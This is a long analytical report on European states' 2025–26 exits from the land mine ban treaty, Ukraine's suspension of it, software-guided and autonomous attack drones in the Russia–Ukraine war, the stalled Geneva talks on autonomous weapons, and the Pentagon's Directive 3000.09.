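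Casualties have since risen again. The 2026 edition of the same survey counted 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84 percent were civilians. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. These totals include casualties from home-made mines and unexploded shells. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025).

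Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the 2025 casualty total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. This is fair globally, but the five countries that left the treaty did not contribute to the total, because they were members for almost all of 2025 and laid no mines. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

### Cluster munitions and American mines

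Lithuania had already left the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, which are shells or bombs that open in the air and scatter many small bomblets. Some of the bomblets fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the convention in July 2024, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to do so. Laurynas Kasčiūnas, then its defence minister, argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would do without. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

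Campaigners warned that an exit from one treaty would encourage exits from others. Twelve days after Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty took effect, the defence ministers of four countries recommended leaving the mine ban. Lithuania's exit may have influenced them, but all four countries feared Russia and might have acted anyway. It had at least shown them that leaving a treaty had few consequences, since other governments mostly responded with statements of regret.

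The United States loosened its limits over the same period. In 2022 President Joe Biden had restricted American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. In November and December 2024 his government announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine. Landmine Monitor describes the transfers as an apparent reversal of a 1992 moratorium on exports. These mines need a battery to explode and become inert when it runs down, usually within two weeks. This lowers the long-term danger, but the convention makes no exception for such mines, and Ukraine was a member.

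Pete Hegseth, President Trump's defense secretary, rescinded Biden's policy in a memorandum in December 2025. He removed the geographical limit and told officials to write a new policy within 90 days.

### Five exits in eight weeks

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. They promised to follow the law of war and protect civilians. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too.

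All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the date each country submitted its withdrawal, which took effect six months later.

| Country | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Withdrawal submitted | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14, 16 April | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0, 8 May | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
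| Estonia | 81 to 1, 4 June | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18, 19 June | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 413 to 15, 25 June | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

More states have left the land mine convention than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the convention now has 162 members.

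### Would the mines help?

The case for mines is that they help a small army defend a long border. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, and no army the size of Finland's could guard all of it closely. A minefield slows attackers and holds them where artillery can hit them. Anti-tank mines alone do this less well, because soldiers on foot can lift them by hand. Anti-personnel mines laid among them make removing them slow and deadly.

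Defence ministries could point to southern Ukraine, where Russian minefields helped stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. Polskie Radio's *Poland to resume anti-personnel mine production* (2026) reports that Russian forces used about 1,500 mines per square kilometre on that front, and gives 1.2 to 1.5 million mines as the equivalent for Poland. At that density, 1.2 million mines would cover a strip one kilometre deep along an 800-kilometre border.

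Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, said in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) that information from Ukrainians about mines and their effects was one reason Finland left the ban. This is better evidence than a general appeal to danger, but attackers in Ukraine also met anti-tank mines, artillery and drones, so it is hard to say how much the anti-personnel mines added. The ICRC's 1996 study is weak for a different reason. It examined whether mines had decided wars, while a defence ministry might be satisfied with delaying an invasion by a few days until its reserves arrived.

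Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring groups around the world to use them again. Norway's example shows that fear of Russia does not automatically make a country leave. It is a limited test, though, because Norway's land border with Russia is under 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated far north.

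Campaigners object mainly to the harm that mines do after a war. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor (2025), said that clearing mined land can take decades and enormous resources, and that mines harm new victims long after the fighting ends. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, raises the same concern about civilians and adds that such purchases erode humanitarian protections. ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, reports concern for people who cross Poland's borders. Some would be on foot, away from roads and unable to read a warning sign.

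A country that mines its own territory will suffer much of the later harm itself, so its judgment is more trustworthy than that of the navies that mined international waters. But weakening the ban mainly harms people elsewhere, such as villagers in countries whose armies may now find mines easier to justify. The five governments had little reason to give that harm full weight.

The exits overrode earlier caution only if the governments still believed that mines were dangerous. Their promises to protect civilians suggest that they did. But they also argued that a disciplined army could map and clear its minefields, so they had partly changed their minds and now thought mines less dangerous than the treaty assumed.

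The threat from Russia was less immediate than in most wartime overrides. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, has called Russia a long-term threat (*Finland seeking one million land mines as it eyes Russian threat*, Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, 2026). Some European intelligence services thought Russia might be ready to attack a NATO country within a few years, a timeline that would only just meet the definition of an acute threat.

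### Why they could not wait

Article 20 of the convention lets any member withdraw if it gives six months' notice and fully explains its reasons. If the country is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The article is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they most want to. In 1907 Marschall warned about rules that circumstances might make impossible to keep, and his warning applies to this kind of provision.

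Article 20 also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave early. A country that waited until war looked certain might be attacked in the fifth month of its notice, which would have kept it in the treaty. A government that saw even a small chance of needing mines in the next war therefore had to decide in peacetime whether to leave. The article probably does restrain members already at war, if they respect it, but it encourages frightened members to leave before they need to.

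### Ukraine suspends its obligations

Ukraine, which had ratified the convention in 2005, could not leave in this way because Russia was already occupying part of its territory. It had also broken the ban before trying to withdraw. Evidence emerged in early 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered small anti-personnel mines around Izium while Russian troops held the city.

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal from the convention on 29 June 2025. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that military analysts said leaving could help slow Russian advances. Article 20 would have delayed the exit until the end of the war, so in July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful and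 counts it and Ukraine's use of mines among grave breaches of the treaty.

Ukraine argued that nobody had foreseen such a war when it joined the treaty, and that the ban gave an advantage to an aggressor that had never accepted it. The general law of treaties lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty.

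Ukraine's case is weak on the first condition because the convention's drafters foresaw war, even if they did not foresee this one. The convention forbids mines "under any circumstances", and Article 20 includes a rule for members at war. If a large invasion were enough to suspend the ban, the ban would protect people only in peacetime and small wars.

A better legal argument rests on self-defence. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty so far as the treaty is incompatible with its right of self-defence. But the commission explained that this excludes treaties designed to apply in armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions, and the mine ban is hard to distinguish from those. Ukraine would also have to show that it could not defend itself without anti-personnel mines, which is harder than showing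 that they help.

Ukraine's moral case for using land mines is stronger than its legal one. It was fighting for its survival against an army that used mines on a huge scale, and it planned to use them mainly on its own land. Its situation comes closer to Walzer's supreme emergency than that of any of the five departing countries. Ukraine still counts as a member, though ABC News reports that the 2026 survey found its forces using the mines.

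### What the five have ordered

Finland wants a million mines, roughly as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012. It plans to spend about €100 million, or €100 a mine, and hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production in 2028. The army wants tripwire mines to fix to trees and pressure mines to lay on or under the ground. By October 2026 it was still gauging the interest of about half a dozen Finnish companies.

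The ban is still slowing Finland's effort to acquire land mines, even though Finland has left it. Demokraatti reports that few foreign suppliers are available because most of Finland's partners are still members and cannot make the mines. Finland also has no old stock. For these two reasons, it will probably have few mines before 2028, although it gained the legal right to use them in January 2026. The new stock could then last for decades, since Mikkonen says that mines keep for more than 50 years in storage.

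Poland has moved faster. In December 2025 Paweł Zalewski, a deputy defence minister, confirmed that it would resume making anti-personnel mines. Poland had told the UN in 1995 that it stopped making them in the mid-1980s. The chief executive of Belma, a state-owned manufacturer, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Independent that the company expects Polish demand for 5 to 6 million mines of all types. RBC-Ukraine's *Poland to resume anti-personnel mine production* puts Belma's output at about 100,000 mines a year and its planned capacity for 2026 at up to 1.2 million.

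Reports of Polish mine orders can mislead because many of the mines were never illegal. UNITED24 Media's *Poland signs $939M mine deal to counter potential Russian incursion* reports that Belma's largest recent contract, worth up to 3.4 billion zlotys ($939 million), is for scatterable anti-tank mines. Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają* reports that the army was still consulting companies about anti-personnel mines in mid-2026. In November, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) described plans to produce millions of anti-personnel mines in Poland and Finland.

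Lithuania has also announced plans to produce mines, while Estonia said in 2025 that it had no plans to make, store or use them. The 2026 survey did not find new mine use in any of the five countries.

### The promised safeguards

Finland says it will lay no live mines in peacetime and will train with harmless copies. Mikkonen also promises that the army will know where its mines are after a war and be able to clear them. Poland says it will use mines only if there is a realistic threat of Russian aggression (Manila Bulletin, *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, 2026). Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026).

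All five countries leaving the Ottawa Convention are still bound by a weaker agreement, a 1996 protocol on mines, which requires armies to record where they lay them. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must either lie inside a fenced, marked and guarded area or destroy and deactivate themselves. Those scattered from a distance must always destroy and deactivate themselves. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

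The peacetime promises are credible because a government gains little by mining its own forests early. The promise to clear the mines after a war is harder to keep. An army that mines hundreds of kilometres in two days will struggle to map and fence every minefield, and the protocol relaxes the fencing duty if enemy action forces the army out of the area. The soldiers who know where the mines are may also die in the fighting.

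The invader may lay mines as well. Most of Finland's mine accidents happened after the Second World War in Lapland, where retreating German troops had mined roads and villages. Deminers destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines around the world in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). That is little more than a tenth of the number Finland wants to buy. Croatia, whose war ended in 1995, declared itself free of land mines on 27 February 2026, a week after Poland left the treaty.

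## Self-guiding drones in Ukraine and Russia, 2022–2026

Nazar Bigun's software steers drones built for the same war that led Ukraine to suspend the land mine ban. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry an explosive and a camera. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and flies the drone into its target. In 2022 this required a working radio link all the way to impact. By 2026 software could fly the last stretch of the attack, and both armies were testing drones whose software also picked the target.

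### Why the radio link fails near the target

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses. Armies put jammers beside valuable targets, such as command bunkers, artillery and air-defence systems, so the noise gets stronger as the drone approaches. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is ten times closer, at 500 metres, the noise reaches the drone 100 times more strongly than the pilot's commands. At 100 metres, the noise is 2,500 times stronger.

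The pilot can also lose the video feed in the last seconds of an attack even if nobody is jamming it. A drone diving on a tank may drop behind trees or a hill, and on a long flight the curve of the earth can block the signal.

The Dispatch reports that jamming has become constant at the front. Russia has long experience with it and was the first country to jam signals in combat, during the same war with Japan that left loose mines off the Chinese coast.

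Some drones now avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the signal instead of radio. Others finish the attack without a pilot, so jamming the link at that stage has no effect. An army would pay for this because it can make each hit cheaper. In a hypothetical case where a drone costs $500 and one in five hits, each hit costs $2,500. If another $100 of electronics raises the rate to two in five, each hit costs $1,500 and takes half as many missions.

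### Pixel lock

NORDA Dynamics, the company Bigun co-founded in 2024, does not make drones. It makes Underdog, a small module that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. The New York Times watched a test in western Ukraine, which went like this:

1. The pilot flew the drone by hand until its camera could see the target, a black car on a farm track.
2. He moved a square cursor over the car, and a small window showed a steady close-up of it.
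3. He selected "pixel lock". The word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner, and cross-hairs settled on the car.
4. He took his hands off the controller. The software kept the car in view and steered the drone towards it.
5. Just before impact he took back control and pulled the drone away, which he could do only because the radio link was still working.

The driver turned and dodged for half an hour, but the drone caught up every time. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, a clear view and only one car to follow.

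Early versions could handle the last 400 metres of an attack. By the summer of 2025, the fifth version could handle 2,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72. In 72 seconds, an ambulance can pull up beside the target, or the target's crew can climb out and surrender. If the link has failed by then, nobody can call off the attack. A person still approves each strike, but as the range grows, more time passes between the approval and the impact.

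NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. The company's list of early hits includes artillery, trucks, mobile radars and a tank, but it does not show how many attacks failed.

### The Bumblebee and the Lupynis

The Bumblebee drone comes from a secretive venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa used one against a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team had moved in. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. Lipa and his navigator checked the building against a map, locked the Bumblebee onto it and gave up manual control. The drone lost its link to the pilot on the way down but still hit the outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone, but Lipa expected the Russians to move.

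According to the manufacturer's pamphlet, Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025. Russian engineers who took apart a damaged one found that it had the limitations of a prototype, but they predicted that the technology would be effective and would spread.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, puts a camera and a small computer on a cheap FPV drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the computer takes over for the last 500 metres and that dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. The company trained its software on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says that artificial intelligence can make a force 10,000 times more effective, but nothing on the battlefield suggests an advantage anywhere near that size.

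At the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common than software-guided drones and caused most battlefield wounds.

### Too few soldiers

Jamming alone would have led engineers to automate only the last stretch of a drone's flight. The shortage of soldiers gave Ukraine a reason to automate target selection too, because a pilot who has to choose every target can attack only one at a time.

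Ukraine's army is outnumbered, and a soldier who moves near the front risks a drone strike. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, a July 2026 interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, describes a zone more than 18 miles wide in which either army can kill anyone on foot or in a vehicle. Fedorov, who had become defence minister in January, argued that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* quotes his reason: "that is how we save the lives of our soldiers".

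Fedorov also wanted to kill and wound Russians faster than Russia could replace them. Kramer reports in *Enter the killer robots* that Fedorov aimed to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 a month to more than 50,000, which he thought would halt the invasion. Some commanders said that his talk of unmanned battle had little to do with muddy trenches and broken bodies. Others welcomed him. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a brigade that adopted FPV drones early, was glad to have a minister he didn't have to explain anything to.

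President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July 2026, a decision that Farrell (2026) calls controversial in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*. Two months later, Fedorov launched a private venture to replace people on the battlefield. *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Fedorov wants humanlike robots at the front within six months and an assault without infantry within a year. The engineers already working on such weapons are more cautious. The captain in the Khartia Brigade who compared the job to climbing the Empire State Building said that weapons able to rank and pursue several kinds of target would need "a waterfall of money".

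### Bigun and the people around him

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Bigun was leading a team of software engineers at a German start-up. Early the next year, when the army had too few FPV drones, he founded a volunteer group that eventually built 200 a month. But pilots told him that fewer of their drones were reaching their targets because the Russians had put up nets, welded cages onto vehicles and started using jammers. He joined others looking for a way past these defenses. This work led to NORDA, which was funded by the Ukrainian government and venture capital firms.

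Bigun's great-uncle was a Ukrainian nationalist under Stalin, and because of this the Soviet authorities sent Bigun's grandfather to Siberia at 16. Both men are buried in the Field of Mars, a cemetery in Lviv where the city has also buried soldiers killed since the invasion. It filled up in December 2025 with almost 1,300 graves, and Lviv opened a second cemetery. Bigun often visits the Field of Mars, and he told The New York Times that feeling the toll of the war there gives him the will to continue.

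After calling the technology a monster, Bigun said, "And I'm not sure where it's going to go." The New York Times notes that software like his could learn to hunt almost anything, including a bus or a lectern where someone is speaking. Rotblat could leave Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but the invasion that led Bigun to start his work is still going on.

Few of his colleagues talk this way. Azhnyuk made cameras for watching pets before the war, and describes his current products as cameras that fling explosives at invaders. He says his drones are "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse full of shells. He is right about the drones he sells now, but people usually worry that autonomous weapons will hit the wrong people or fall into the wrong hands, and both could happen without the drones rebelling. The founder of another Ukrainian company,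 X-Drone, told The New York Times that any tactical equation with a person in it could have AI. His company has trained drones to find a fixed target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot.

Fedorov told Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think". He also called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries that have them would be protected. But nuclear weapons deter partly because few countries can build them, and his engineers make drones from parts that anyone can order.

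Bigun's case therefore fits the definition of an override, but most of the others don't. Azhnyuk and Fedorov seem to think the weapons are less dangerous than their critics do. According to NPR, however, Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, while his own forces were testing drones that choose their targets. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that a drone pilot at the front predicted in 2023 that the two sides would race for autonomous systems as the superpowers had raced for nuclear weapons.

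### Ten drones near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer and co-owner of a drone company, who was speaking at a press event held by a Ukrainian embassy.

He said that the army had launched ten quadcopters near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched the area and attacked what it found. Nobody could watch or intervene because, he said, "there is no connection to the drone at all". Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers,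 one truck".

If he is right, these were autonomous weapons by any definition, and they killed people. Earlier reports are weaker evidence of such killings. A UN panel suggested that a Turkish-made drone had hunted soldiers in Libya in 2020, but did not establish that anyone died. Reports from Ukraine in 2023 were about attacks on vehicles.

But the account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, no footage shows the drones striking anything. People inferred the result from what later flights found, and this was one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, where many things could have wrecked a truck. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones. In his favour, the result he described is unimpressive for ten drones, and he would probably have claimed more if he were making it up. He also said that the project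 had since stalled because of existing limits, which is unlikely to help him sell drones.

Outsiders did not know the test had happened. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian military AI at CSIS, told GZERO Media that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". One secret test does not contradict her, since the army had not put the drones into regular use. But it suggests that public knowledge of these weapons can lag events by a year or two.

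### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small, winged Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators say an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and its software then selected what to hit there. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Bondar calls the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

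Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times' investigation, sets out the evidence:

- The Molniya drones that the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside the drones, a small computer made for robots and machine vision.
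- The computer was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that the experts said listed the kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. One of these was propane tanks.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone at the end. They do not show that software chose the target, since a drone following a fixed route to a fixed point would also be silent. The evidence for that is the code, which only experts on the Ukrainian side are known to have read, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian crimes. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but the newspaper did not show the wreck of the one that killed the three people. However, Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its own, and Ukraine had found similar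 wreckage before July.

Even if the investigators are right about everything, the software did not choose to attack these three people. A person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of the target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) describes it as crashing into a wall. A working drone might have killed more people by igniting the propane. The deaths are therefore evidence that a person chose to strike a place full of civilians, and that the software was too crude to fly there safely with nobody able to correct it.

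The strike is also close to the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because a person chose the station but software chose which tank to hit. It resembles the case of the scattered tank formation, which is hard to classify under the Pentagon's wording.

| Weapon | What a person decides | What software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | The target and the whole flight | Nothing about the attack |
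| Drone with Underdog | Which vehicle or building to hit | The path over the last 2,000 metres or less |
| Molniya, by the Ukrainian account | Which site to attack | Which object at the site to hit |
| The 2024 quadcopters, by Kokhanovskyy's account | Which area to search | What to attack there |

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Fedorov said in July 2026 that a drone that picks its own targets without a radio link to a pilot had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone was not yet in mass production, and nobody has reported deaths from it.

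### What Ukraine's rules require

Accounts of the Ukrainian rules seem to contradict each other. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage. The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on such weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a narrower ban on only the final targeting of people.

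The most likely explanation is that the ministry has an internal rule not backed by any law or published policy. Bondar, quoted by AI Frontiers, said Ukraine had only a white paper with no legal force from the Minister of Digital Transformation. According to the white paper, Ukraine aimed to avoid limiting military AI and to comply with international law. Bondar thought these goals were hard to reconcile.

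If Kokhanovskyy is right that the rule stopped his project, it has some effect. It is less clear whether the Crimean tests complied with it. They would be consistent with a ban on targeting people if the drones attacked only equipment, but attacking a truck usually endangers its driver too. It is also not known whether the rule already existed when the army sent out the ten quadcopters in 2024.

An unpublished rule is also easy to loosen, because a ministry can presumably change its own instructions without telling anyone. Leaving the land mine ban, by contrast, took a vote in each of five parliaments. Officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing loosening the rule with defence companies.

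Ukraine has a practical reason to keep a person involved, as well as a moral one. Technicians who work with self-guiding drones told The New York Times that the drones tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Software trained to recognize tanks cannot necessarily tell which side a tank belongs to, because the two armies use many of the same Soviet designs. Soldiers are even harder to tell apart, especially when they are muddy and wearing camouflage. During the NORDA test, the pilot turned the drone toward the van he was in, and the cursor briefly marked it as a possible target. He steered away, but a drone in "Terminator mode" would have had no pilot to do so.

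This may be why Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology focuses on recognising military equipment rather than soldiers. Autonomy also makes sense in air defence, where drones hunt other drones and a mistake is less likely to kill someone. dev.ua reports that Ukrainian interceptors have begun shooting down Russian Shahed attack drones autonomously.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because an operator is under pressure to defer to a faster and seemingly authoritative machine. This pressure is a serious problem when software proposes a target and a tired soldier has a few seconds to agree. It matters less with pixel lock, where the pilot finds the target and the software only follows it.

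### The argument from survival

Hoskins also thinks international law will always clash to some extent with a fight for survival. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he said. Fedorov made the same argument in 2025 when he warned about defeat. Russia occupies part of Ukraine and attacks its cities, so the threat is as acute as in any of the earlier cases. This reasoning does not apply to Russia in the same way, since losing the war would not destroy it.

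The main opponents of autonomous weapons do not deny the danger to Ukraine. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". The ICRC takes a more limited position. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and for restrictions on the rest. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told UNITED24 Media that the current law needs clarity.

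These positions conflict less than they appear to. Ukraine's strongest evidence of military need concerns jamming, and terminal guidance solves that problem while a person still chooses the target. Neither Asaro's line nor the ICRC's proposed bans would prohibit most of Bigun's work. The dispute is over letting software choose the target, and the evidence that survival requires this is much weaker. In a 2024 test, ten drones hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, and one academic told New Scientist that the army must have learned from it that keeping people in the loop works better.

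The balance could change as software improves. If Russia sends large groups of drones that no longer need pilots, Ukraine may not have enough people to approve each shot in reply. It would then have a real claim of necessity, at least for attacks on other machines. The ICRC's bans would still put it at a disadvantage if the best targets were infantry. But nobody has yet shown that Ukraine would fight less effectively if humans kept choosing the human targets, and the chance that a weapon might help is not enough to meet Walzer's standard of a supreme emergency.

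If selecting a target without a person is always wrong, as Asaro holds, the ban should cover interceptors that shoot down unmanned drones over a city, and few people would accept that. The ICRC avoids this problem by judging a weapon by what it attacks and how predictable it is.

### The talks in Geneva

The most obvious source of any new international rule would be the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers and the 1996 rules on mines. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

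A group of government experts met in March and again from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Under the UN's *Provisional agenda*, it was to work out by consensus what an instrument might contain, "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be binding or non-binding. On the last day, a Reuters article by Le Poidevin described American and Russian opposition. The experts adopted a heavily weakened report.

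The members then held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and some countries wanted to finish within a year. The military powers that objected, including Israel, argued that the existing law of war was enough. According to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), the United States preferred to spend five years on a non-binding agreement.

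*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of the UN talks in Geneva. The majority first agreed to a mixture of binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for countries to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions. The session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises The Guardian.

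The countries therefore agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, which adds little to what the experts were already doing. The law professor Ziegler (2026) fairly describes the result in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia was using these weapons at the time and had the most direct reason to avoid a limit on them, and the consensus rule let it block one without persuading any other country.

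Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to make one outside the CCW. Campaigners did this with land mines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only a weaker protocol. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also start without Russia, China and the United States.

### What could be undone after the war

A ceasefire could quickly end the use of these drones. Stockpiles would also be less of a problem than they were with gas or mines, since an attack destroys the drone and both armies use them up fast. Unexploded drones would remain, but there would not be millions of them buried and armed, as there are with mines.

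But a new stock would take little time or money to build. Many Ukrainian drones run on hobby computers such as the Raspberry Pi. Nvidia's Jetson Orin module costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with it. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one in a Russian cruise missile. According to The Insider, the module's markings showed it was made in March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. If sanctions cannot keep the module from Russia during a war, they are unlikely to keep it from everyone else afterwards.

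Ukraine holds more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos, some showing how people run or hide as a drone approaches. In 2026 the defence ministry opened the collection to companies from allied countries for training AI models, on condition that Ukraine receives the models. About 20 companies had expressed interest by May. This is a reasonable bargain for a country that needs weapons now, but no peace agreement could undo the training of those companies' models.

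Checking compliance with a written limit would be harder still. An inspector can find a gas shell or count warheads, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be a software setting. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports soldiers' accounts that the Bumblebee works with or without a pilot. An army could show inspectors such a drone in piloted mode and switch it to unpiloted mode the next day.

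The title of that article is a quotation meaning that the development can no longer be stopped. The article is an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, who handles communications for The Fourth Law, a company that sells autonomous drones and benefits if people believe this. He is probably right about the technology. Whether armies let it choose human targets is a separate question, and by most accounts Ukraine still has a rule about that.

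## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

The United States has had a public rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The Department of Defense rewrote it in January 2023. Ukraine, which has never published its own rule, might loosen it because the country is fighting for survival. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to weigh risks "as if we were at war", although the United States was in no such danger.

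### What the directive requires

The directive requires only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or always require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

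The main restraint is review by senior officials. An autonomous weapon needs their approval before formal development and again before fielding (any operational use, even of a prototype). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

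| Subject | What reviewers check before development | What they check before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Trials and training have demonstrated it |
| Failures | The design makes them rare and limits the harm | Safeguards work, and someone watches for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered enemy countermeasures, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
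| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished their review |

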